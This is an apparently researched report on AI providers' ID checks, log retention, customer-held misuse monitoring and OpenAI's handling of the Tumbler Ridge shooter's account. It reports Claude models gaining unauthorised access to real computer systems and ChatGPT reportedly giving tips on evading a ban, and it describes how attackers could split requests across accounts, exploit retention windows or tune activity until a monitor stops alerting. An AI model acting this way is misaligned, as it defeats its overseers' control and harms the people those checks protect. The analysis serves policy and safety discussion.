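| Without the check | Policy doesn't explain | Account stays disabled | Teenage version continues |

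OpenAI also checks the ID of people who run organisations on its API. When it introduced the scheme in April 2025, each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now limits each person to one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block people who try to verify more. Staff cannot override a result or give details of a decision, but an organisation that isn't approved keeps the access it already had.

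ChatGPT users can face ID checks unrelated to age. In *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI reserves the right to ask users for government ID for compliance and security reasons, without exceptions. The Information, contrasting OpenAI with another company, reported that OpenAI "doesn't require ID verification", which is true of most users but not all.

### Suspended after showing a Russian passport

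In October 2026 several Russian citizens reported that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts immediately after they uploaded their passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian who lived in New Zealand on a four-year visa and used a paid Claude subscription for work. Anthropic serves New Zealand and had charged for the subscription two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One published a letter from Anthropic that cited "a large number of signals associated with your account" but did not name any. Another lost an appeal but could still export old conversations.

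Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and nobody outside the company knows the cause. Its published rules restrict access by location and company ownership, not nationality, so they do not cover a Russian employee in Auckland. The ownership rule, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, bars companies that are more than half owned from places such as China, wherever they operate.

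One possible explanation is that Anthropic's system treats the country on the document as evidence of where the user lives. This fits Meduza's report of bans on people who live outside Russia but have no residence permit elsewhere. But the accounts may also have looked suspicious beforehand. If Aciman's description is right, everyone who saw the request had already been flagged, and the passport may have had little to do with the decision. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) dates an earlier wave of bans from 1 October. Those bans hit users in Russia itself, where Anthropic offers no service, so Anthropic was clearly doing some location checks.

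Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. Chinese users' experiences also suggest that it wasn't a simple passport ban. EconoTimes reports that some kept their accounts after showing Chinese passports, while one passed a check on 31 October and lost the account after a second on 12 November. These are users' own stories, and people who pass a check without trouble rarely post about it. By mid-November, Anthropic hadn't published how many people it checks and bans, which could settle much of this.

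If the company is using passports to infer location, they are poor evidence, because millions of people live outside the country that issued theirs. A visa, a lease or a local bank statement would be much better evidence that the man in New Zealand lives there. A passport does show citizenship, which Anthropic had no quick way to check when it suspended Fable 5 in June.

Users can also easily get round the restrictions by changing supplier. The Information describes a founder in Beijing who lost access to Claude Code soon after Anthropic announced its ID policy, though he didn't know whether the two were connected. He spent the weekend using OpenAI's Codex, although OpenAI bars customers in China too.

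### Lost documents and lost anonymity

Some honest users can't pass these checks. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse temporary paper IDs, so a person waiting for a replacement driving licence may have no acceptable ID. Neither company accepts a digital licence for an identity check, even one issued by a government. Users also need a suitable camera for the live selfie. These problems probably affect few people, but some of them already have trouble proving their identity elsewhere.

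Other users refuse to verify their identity. In a Hacker News thread called *Identity verification on Claude*, started by bathory, a user outside the United States wrote that a check through Persona was "sufficient to kill my use of Claude altogether". A few angry comments don't show how many customers have left, and Anthropic's restrictions on its strongest models had already annoyed this user. A paying customer may also have little left to hide, since the company already has their payment card details and possibly years of their conversations.

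People ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, violent partners and trouble at work, partly because nobody they know will find out. PPC Land notes that Anthropic separates content flagged by its systems from the user's account but can reconnect the two to enforce its rules. For a free account under an invented name, this may reveal only an email address, but after an ID check it can reveal a legal name and a face. Anthropic promises not to share verification data for marketing, but it will respond to valid legal demands. In February the US Department of Justice argued in a court filing that attorney-client privilege does not protect conversations with Claude.

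People who use a free account because it isn't in their name lose the most from ID checks. A woman asking how to leave a violent husband is doing nothing a safeguard should stop, but she may well close the window if asked for her passport. Her leaving would not appear in any company's figures for misuse or failed checks.

### Stored documents can leak

Stored images of passports and faces are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an attack on a customer service contractor might have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had been using the photos to review appeals about age. Adults wrongly classified as minors on ChatGPT now submit ID photos for the same purpose.

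Discord later chose Persona for age checks, then backed off after users objected, according to the Miami Herald. *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (Constantin, 2026) mentions Persona files that turned up on an exposed internet address. This raises concerns about the company's security, but it doesn't establish that any Claude user's documents leaked.

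The longer a contractor keeps ID images, the more people a break-in exposes. If a service checks 1,000 people a day, a break-in exposes about 7,000 people when the contractor deletes images after seven days, and 365,000 when it keeps them for a year. A stolen face template is also worse than a stolen password, because the victim can't change their face. Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes Claude users' documents. The Miami Herald points out that Roblox, a games company that also uses Persona, says it deletes images immediately after processing.

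Anthropic could easily improve on this by publishing a deadline. OpenAI manages to with the same contractor.

### What an ID check proves

Passing a check with an identity document and a live selfie gives the company good evidence that the document is genuine and belongs to the person holding it, but doesn't show who will use the account afterwards. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, relays unconfirmed reports of middlemen paying people in supported countries to pass Claude's check so that the middlemen could resell the accounts.

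Government ID checks mainly help by making bans harder to escape. Without them, a spammer who loses an account can open another in minutes with a new email address. If each person can verify only one account, the spammer has to find and pay another person each time.

To enforce a ban, though, someone has to keep a record of the banned user. If the contractor deletes everything, that user can come back with the same passport. The company could keep a scrambled version of the document number instead of the image, which would be much less useful to a thief, but the number usually changes when the user renews the passport. A face template stays usable for longer, which also makes it more sensitive. Age checks don't have this problem because the company needs the answer only once, so it can promise early deletion much more easily for age than for identity.

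As with the security professionals, an ID check also doesn't show what a user intends to do. It has some value, because the customer who wants to write to pensioners might be deterred by knowing that the police could trace the account. But a careful criminal will use somebody else's identity, and honest users will still have had to reveal who they are.

### Proving one fact at a time

Many of these costs arise because a passport contains far more than the company needs. A privacy-preserving credential lets a person prove a single fact, such as being an adult, without showing the rest. Suppose Ravi wants to prove his age to a chatbot company. In a well-designed system:

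1. An issuer that Ravi already deals with, such as a government office or a bank, checks his documents once. It puts a credential on his phone with a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the issuer can produce.
2. The phone ties the credential to a secret key in its hardware, so that a copy of the file won't work on another device.
3. The chatbot company asks for proof that the user is over 18 and sends a fresh random number with the request. This prevents anyone from reusing a recorded answer.
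4. The phone replies with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company learns that a trusted issuer has certified this user as an adult. It doesn't learn Ravi's name, his date of birth or which credential he used.
5. The company checks the proof against the issuer's public key and records "adult". It has no document to lose.

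Claude's age check offers something close to this. A user who already has Yoti's digital ID app can share only an "over 18" attribute, and Anthropic receives a pass or a fail. But Yoti runs both the app and the check, so users have to trust it not to track where they prove their age. The selfie option also avoids documents, but software that estimates age from a face is unreliable for a 19-year-old who looks 16.

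The same method could prove other facts. Anthropic's regional rules depend on where a user lives, so a credential for "lives in New Zealand" would be enough to apply them without revealing the user's citizenship.

To enforce a ban, a company needs a different fact, which is whether the person signing up has signed up before. Ravi's phone can put a secret unique to him and the name of the service through a one-way function, tag = H(secret, service), and prove that it calculated the tag correctly. He gets the same tag every time he signs up with that company and an unrelated one everywhere else. If the company bans the tag, Ravi can't return under a new email address, but the company never learns his name and can't use the tag to link him to his accounts with other companies.

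Lending is the obvious weakness. If proofs of adulthood leave no trace, one adult could vouch for a thousand teenagers and the company couldn't tell. The tag partly fixes this by limiting each person to one account per service, but it also makes all of Ravi's visits to that service recognisable as his, and he could still sell the account. A thief who has the phone and its passcode can also prove whatever its owner could.

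The issuers matter even more. A careless or corrupt issuer can give credentials to any number of adults who don't exist, and if two issuers each give Ravi a secret, he can get a second tag and escape his ban. If he loses his phone, the issuer has to restore the old secret, because a new one would also let him escape the ban. But an issuer that keeps a copy of the secret could use it to work out which accounts are his. Somebody still has to check documents at the first step, so people who have none, or whose government won't issue the credential, remain shut out.

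## Thirty-day retention and logs held by the customer

An identity check can't show what a user does afterwards, so companies also search stored conversations for misuse. Many banks, hospitals and law firms object to that storage. In June 2026 Anthropic made storage a condition of using its strongest models, and by November it was testing a system in which business customers keep the records themselves.

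### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after responding. Classifiers can still screen each exchange as it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic offer ZDR to approved business customers, mainly for API access. Without ZDR, OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse.

Regulated firms want ZDR because they would often be sending a model other people's confidential information. A law firm holds privileged papers, a bank holds information that could move share prices, and a drug company holds reports of side effects. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, when such a firm adds another company that stores its data, it has to tell its own customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and audits. Conversations that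 the provider doesn't store also can't be stolen if someone breaks into its systems.

Providers still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. If its systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which the law requires it to report. Some features also require storage. For example, ZDR doesn't cover files that developers upload through Anthropic's Files API, and Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block such uploads. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, calls ZDR one name for several separate promises, which seems fair.

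### Five requests from three accounts

Anthropic's case for storing data is that attackers can spread misuse over many sessions and accounts, as the GTG-1002 hackers did. For example, a thief who has stolen three employees' logins at a logistics company could use them to spread requests to Claude across three accounts.

| Day | Account | Request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | Summarise a regional water company's job adverts for IT staff, including the software they mention |
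| 3 | B | Explain which versions of a remote-access program have published flaws |
| 6 | B | Write a script that checks whether each address on a list is online |
| 9 | C | Rewrite the text of a staff login page to match a house style |
| 11 | C | Find out when shifts usually change in a water company's control room |

A job applicant might send the first of these five requests, and a system administrator the next two. Together, the five look like preparation for a break-in at the water company. A classifier that discards each exchange after assessing it can only assess the requests one at a time.

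The evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning such a break-in, and that person is ten times as likely as an honest user to send each request. After one request, the chance that the sender is an attacker is only about one in 10,000. Each further request multiplies the odds by ten, so after five they are about even. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent evidence, which they may not be, since an IT contractor working for the water company could easily send all five.

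Storing only a score for each exchange would not help much, because the requests are connected by their content and all five scores would be low. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) cites Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, on the general point that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one works. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 300 would succeed about 95% of the time. But this is a weaker argument for keeping data for a month than slow campaigns are, since an attacker can send 300 near-identical prompts in minutes and a system could catch them by keeping data only briefly.

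### Thirty days of storage

Anthropic's rule took effect on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic or its cloud partner stores everything customers send to and receive from those models for 30 days, then deletes it automatically. Anthropic has since extended the rule to versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both models, according to its *Covered Models*. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch on storage for at least part of their account or stay with older models.

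By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log the reviewers cannot alter records every access. This should discourage snooping, provided someone other than the reviewers checks the log. Anthropic may keep text longer than 30 days if its systems have flagged it or the law requires it. The company promises not to train on business customers' data without permission.

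Thirty-day retention is long enough for many campaigns. It would cover the eleven days in the example and the two weeks or less that Anthropic took to detect GTG-1002. But if an attacker sent one request every five weeks, the logs would never contain two of them at once.

Business customers resisted the rule. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation allows storage for a justified purpose and a limited time, so this claim overstates its restrictions, but a firm's contracts with its own clients can be much stricter.

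On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers hold the stored data themselves. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR for internal work.

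This stopgap is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for the rule. In the same announcement, Anthropic cited the theft of business customers' credentials as a reason to monitor traffic over time, and thieves can steal credentials from companies with ZDR too. The real-time classifiers still ran, and an established bank is less likely to be an attacker than an unknown start-up. Even so, Anthropic evidently decided that it could do without analysis across sessions for these customers for a few months.

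### Who holds the logs, and who reads them

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes the design. If the logistics company used it with all the options switched on, the five requests would be handled roughly like this:

1. Claude answers each request, and the real-time classifiers screen it as usual.
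2. The system moves the prompt and the answer into storage that the logistics company rents from a cloud provider, and encrypts them with the logistics company's own key. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider keeps a copy.
3. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of this stored text. It looks for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen logins.
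4. The monitor connects the five requests and produces a Safety Case, an alert that contains neither prompts nor answers.
5. The logistics company's security staff collect the alert, open the transcripts in their own storage and investigate. They then report back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*.

Anthropic runs the monitor for its direct customers. For customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google's equivalent service, the cloud provider runs the monitor, and the data stays in that provider's environment.

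The monitor has to decrypt the text to analyse it, so it can read the text even when the customer holds the key. Holding the key protects the customer from curious employees and from thieves who copy the storage. Customers still have to trust that the software passes on only what Anthropic promises. Gogia thought the architecture of OpenAI's similar system was entirely feasible and that verifying it was the hard part. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who leads the company's work on such systems, includes software updates among the challenges. A customer may inspect one version of the monitor and get another the following week.

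Anthropic's developer documentation still allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years "even with ZDR", and makes no exception for EFS. That doesn't fit well with the promise to keep no copy.

The logistics company's own investigators would probably do better than Anthropic's. They know that the company has no contract with the water company, and they can ask the three employees whether they sent the requests, whereas an Anthropic reviewer could only guess. Many regulated firms also restrict who may see certain material, and their own staff are already trained and cleared to handle it.

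Customers take on more work in return. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warns security chiefs at regulated firms that they must now staff the alert queue. If a company ran 200,000 sessions a week and the monitor flagged one in 10,000, its staff would get 20 alerts. At half an hour each, these would take a trained investigator ten hours a week, most of it probably spent on false positives. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider charges for the storage. Customers also lose some features, including batch processing and the agents that Anthropic hosts.

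### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which according to Convective began rolling out on 22 September. The system also analyses related conversations in storage that the customer controls. The main difference is that, although only the customer receives the full alert, OpenAI receives its category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account.

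| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | ZDR with Private Safety Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Customer | Customer |
| Whether the provider's staff can read it | Yes, through a logged route, for example after a flag | No | No, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Who gets the flag | Anthropic | Customer | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
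| Who investigates | Anthropic | Customer | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement |

Gogia, quoted by CBINEWS in August, said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted customers to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Since September, Anthropic has moved further than OpenAI towards the customer-held approach it had resisted, because it now sends the flag to the customer as well.

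### When the customer is the culprit

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the culprit is an outside thief or a junior employee, but not if the culprit runs the company. If GTG-1002 had set up a front company and got it into EFS, the attackers would have received the Safety Cases themselves. They could then have worked out which activities set off the monitor and changed their methods until the alerts stopped.

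Anthropic has some protection against a dishonest customer, because it decides which organisations are eligible and its classifiers still screen each exchange. The customer is also supposed to report back on flagged exchanges, but can dismiss a correct flag as a false positive, and Anthropic's staff have no transcripts to check this against. The victims are often outsiders, such as the pensioners who receive five hundred fraudulent messages. EFS protects the customer's data from everyone else, which does not help these victims if the customer is the fraudster. If its staff cannot read the transcripts, a provider also cannot give them to the police as evidence.

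OpenAI's signal helps more in this case, because OpenAI can suspend a customer who ignores the alerts. But the signal is weak evidence, since a category such as offensive hacking, marked as severe, applies equally to a criminal and a hired penetration tester. If misuse is rare, most of these signals will be false alarms, and OpenAI can't read the conversations to identify them. An honest customer can appeal by sharing the transcripts, but the confidentiality rules that led it to choose ZDR may forbid this. Tetali also lists appeals as an unsolved problem.

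OpenAI has reserved the power to make a model ineligible for zero data retention (ZDR) for a specific customer, store what its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severely risky activity. It must first notify the customer in writing. The notice is fair to an honest firm, which can then object or stop sending sensitive material, but it also lets a guilty firm stop before OpenAI starts storing flagged content. The power therefore seems more useful for driving suspects away than for finding out what they did.

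Customer review also has a drawback when the model itself misbehaves. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Pogorelec notes that EFS can flag agents that act beyond their users' intentions, and an honest customer would want to know about this. But Anthropic needs to see what went wrong to correct the model, and it could do so only if the customer were willing to share an embarrassing transcript.

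### One attacker, twenty customers

Suppose the thief has stolen logins from 20 companies and sends five requests through each. A provider that stores all the traffic has all 100 requests and can look for links between them, such as the many that concern the same water company. If the 20 companies hold their own logs instead, each has only five of these requests, spread over several weeks and mixed in with thousands of ordinary ones.

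Software could in principle compare the 20 stores without anyone reading them. Anthropic promises analysis across sessions and accounts, but doesn't say in its announcement whether the monitor may compare accounts that belong to different customers. The cloud arrangements make comparison harder still, because if the stolen logins belong to customers of Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each company has only part of the evidence.

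As a compromise, each monitor could send the provider a scrambled fingerprint of the organisation that seems to be the target. Twenty matching fingerprints would justify a closer look, and the text would stay with the customer. But the provider could learn which companies its customers were writing about by calculating the fingerprint of every well-known company and checking for matches. A bank advising on a secret takeover would not accept that. Having an independent body compare the fingerprints would reduce the risk, but customers would have to trust another organisation.

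### Clio and the use of summaries

Anthropic had an earlier method for finding patterns while limiting what its staff read. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) described it in *Clio*. The system works in stages, with Claude doing the reading:

- It extracts facts from each conversation, such as the topic and the language.
- It groups conversations with similar topics.
- It writes a title and a summary for each group, with instructions to leave out private details.
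- It arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can go from a broad subject to a narrow one.

Clio leaves out groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining summaries for identifying details before staff see them.

To test Clio, the team generated nearly 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics, and Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that its summaries reflect what people talk about in general, but weaker evidence that it finds attackers, who don't announce their topic. The minimum group size also hinders detection because it hides dangers that only one person poses.

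Clio exposed a coordinated network of automated accounts that were writing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. For this kind of safety work, Anthropic let a small number of authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts, which gives up some privacy. Anthropic also excluded organisations with ZDR agreements, so Clio never covered the gap that EFS is meant to fill.

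Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, which studies the jobs and tasks people use Claude for. To look for misuse, Anthropic uses account-by-account summaries, which suit a search for offenders better than grouping everyone by topic. Clio's privacy depends on a model following instructions, a weakness that *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from outside the company, addresses with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to put a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the result. The noise removes some detail, and the limit makes the method poorly suited to catching one person.

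### The chats that Character.AI left behind

All of these arrangements depend on the company that holds the data staying in business and keeping its promises. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its stored conversations then became an asset it could sell to pay creditors. State attorneys general moved to block the sale (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*).

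In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the service will keep running and user data will transfer with it, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

The transfer partly benefits people who still use the service, because without it their characters would have no memory of earlier conversations. People who lost interest years ago but never deleted their accounts gain nothing from it, and may have told a character things they would not tell the new owner. Automatic deletion after 30 days would have left the buyer with at most one month of conversations, but it would also have erased the history that current users want.

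The business arrangements would have protected these users better, but consumers can't get them. OpenAI offers Private Safety Processing to API customers, and Anthropic's consumer plans do not qualify for ZDR. A bank can now keep its prompts in its own storage under its own key, while a person who asks Claude about a diagnosis through a consumer account has to let Anthropic store the conversation.

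## The Tumbler Ridge account: what a company does with what it sees

Providers store consumers' conversations partly to find dangerous users, and they must then decide what to do about them. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account over violent content but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's holder, by then 18, killed eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Two victims were relatives at home. The others were an educational assistant and five children at the local secondary school.

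### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

OpenAI's fullest explanation of how it handled the account is a letter from O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for referral.

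Accounts of that threshold differ on whether a plan must be both credible and imminent, or only one of the two. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard quotes OpenAI's test as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A detailed plan for an attack next year would be credible but not imminent, so it would meet the test only if the wording is "or".

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to contact the police. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* reports that some of them urged the company's leaders to do so. In a lawsuit filed in September 2026, British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended a report and that leaders including the chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled them. But Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the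 province got this from the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The lawsuit therefore doesn't independently confirm the newspaper's story.

Outsiders have had trouble judging whether the reviewers applied the threshold correctly. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history, as Weichel reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). In December, documents filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI described the attacker playing out a school shooting dozens of times in exchanges with ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. These exchanges are alarming, but they count against the June decision only to the extent that the reviewers could see them at the time.

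### Detecting, banning and reporting

OpenAI now publishes its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

| Decision | Question for the company | Cost of a wrong "yes" | Outcome in June 2025 |
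| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Does this conversation need a closer look? | A stranger reads private messages | Software flagged the account |
| Banning | Has the user broken the rules? | The user loses the account, but can appeal | OpenAI banned the account |
| Reporting | Is somebody in danger? | Police may question, search or detain a harmless person | OpenAI did not report |

People had already read the conversations, and the reported disagreement was about what to do next, so better detection would not have settled whether to report.

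Suppose the reviewers knew that one in 200 users who write such messages will attack somebody. Suppose also that a police visit prevents one attack in four. If OpenAI reported 800 of these users, four would be attackers. The police would stop one of them and visit 796 people who would not have attacked anyone.

More generally, reporting a user to the police does more good than harm if p × s × A > (1 − p) × V. Here p is the chance that the user will attack, s is the chance that the police would prevent it, A is the harm of an attack and V is the harm of a needless visit. Better detection makes the estimate of p more accurate. The police largely determine s. Somebody still has to decide how many needless visits are acceptable to prevent one shooting.

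The choice is hard because software cannot pick out the four attackers from the other 796. Two people can write the same messages in June when only one of them will go on to attack anyone, and that person may not have decided to do it yet.

### The second account

Banning a violent user stops the model from helping them through that account, but it also warns them that the company is watching and stops the company from seeing what they do next. If nobody tells the police, the ban can leave everyone knowing less about a dangerous person than before.

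OpenAI's system for catching banned users who come back missed the attacker's second account, which the company discovered only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary wrote that the company then gave the account to the police. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) relays a report that ChatGPT offered tips on avoiding another ban.

Better detection would have helped here, and OpenAI has promised to strengthen it. ID checks that limit each person to one account would also make a ban harder to escape, but everyone else would have to show their documents too. Still, catching the second account would only have meant that OpenAI had to decide again whether to tell the police.

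A company could instead leave a worrying account open and watch it. That might produce clearer evidence, but the model would meanwhile be talking to someone who may be planning a killing. If the company bans the account and reports it at the same time, those conversations end and the police know about the person even after the company can no longer monitor them. This is a good reason to consider a report whenever a company bans someone for apparently planning violence, although it doesn't determine how strong the evidence should be.

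### What Canada demanded and what OpenAI changed

Solomon and other federal ministers met OpenAI in Ottawa on 24 February 2026. They threatened legislation unless the company changed how it alerts the police, as Osman reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (2026). In O'Leary's letter, sent two days after the meeting, OpenAI promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

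O'Leary also disclosed in the letter that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago". Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a method and a time in the conversation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with hard cases. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

That concession makes the date of the change important. Global News asked when the company had made the change in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, and had received no answer to similar questions the day before. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI already had a rule under which it would have reported the account and a record of banning it. Reviewing old bans for violence might then have led to a report before the attack. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had done this,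 though it would have taken fairly little work because reviewers had already read those cases once.

The current rule still requires an "imminent" risk, which is odd if reviewers don't need to know the timing. US prosecutors, who charged an American man with conspiracy in October 2026, allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations in private messages from November 2025, five months after the ban. If active preparation began only then, an attack was probably not imminent in June in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today suggests that its reviewers now read "imminent" quite loosely.

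Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW.

In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The bill would set safety requirements for AI chatbots as well as social media, and create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce them (Government of Canada, 2026). *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) had urged ministers in February to bring chatbots under such a law. It pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had decided whether the case met the company's own threshold.

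Michael Geist (2026) opposed that approach in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*. The earlier bill, which died before becoming law, dealt with harmful content online, whereas ministers were now considering reports to the police about private chats. These are different problems because a public post may do harm by being seen, while a private message to a chatbot matters mainly as evidence of what its writer might do.

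Victims' families and the province have filed more than thirty lawsuits against OpenAI. The province wants damages, including for a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. If a California judge grants that order, it could set a reporting rule for Canadian users before Canada's parliament does.

### Whether a report would have prevented the attack

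British Columbia asserts in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", as Brenna Owen reports in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026). The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) polices Tumbler Ridge.

There is a decent case for this, because the police knew things that OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not. Officers had visited the home several times over the attacker's mental health, most recently in spring 2025. On one visit within the previous two years, they had seized firearms, which they later returned at the lawful owner's request. Violent messages that looked ambiguous to an OpenAI reviewer might have looked much worse to an officer who knew this history.

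A report could also have mattered well after June. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns were returned about a month before the attack. If that is right, a warning from OpenAI could have been on file when the authorities considered the owner's request to get them back.

But the same history weakens the province's claim. The police already had serious reasons to worry about this person, and neither the visits nor the seizure prevented the attack. An officer who visited in June 2025 might have found nothing to justify an arrest. The word "could" in the lawsuit is reasonable, but nobody can know whether a call would have been enough.

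Even a modest chance of preventing eight deaths would justify many unnecessary phone calls. Most people who argue for a lower threshold need to show only that OpenAI gave up a real chance to prevent the attack, not that a report would certainly have worked. By saying it would now make the report, OpenAI has more or less conceded that it gave up such a chance.

The case supports relaxing the requirement that a threat be imminent more than it supports accepting weaker evidence. When a threat seems credible, eight months' notice gives the police more options than eight hours', such as speaking to the family, checking for weapons or arranging medical help. Reporting threats that the reviewers don't find credible mostly adds to the number of harmless people the police visit.

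### What a lower threshold would cost

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. The company linked to news reports of two cases as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was a cyberstalking case in Florida. In the other, investigators accused a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers.

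OpenAI passed information about the farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and argues that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it isn't, a man spent nearly eight weeks in custody because of what he wrote to a chatbot. The lawyer's point about the missing replies matters either way, because "Then he loads the gun" means one thing if the chatbot has just suggested the next chapter of a thriller and another if it has just asked what the user is going to do tonight. Companies that report a user should send the whole exchange, although this gives the police more of the user's private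 conversation.

Anthropic's reports to police raise a different concern, because the company gave police identifying information about Claude users, sometimes when its own security staff doubted that the threat was credible. Anthropic had filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). Five of the threats appeared in conversations with Claude.

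Anyone may report a threat against themselves, and a company has a duty to protect its employees. An explicit threat against a named person is also easier to act on than a series of violent scenarios. But a child in Tumbler Ridge had nobody inside OpenAI to report a threat on their behalf. Companies will probably find it easier to report doubtful threats when their own staff are the targets, which is a reason to apply the same written test whoever the target is.

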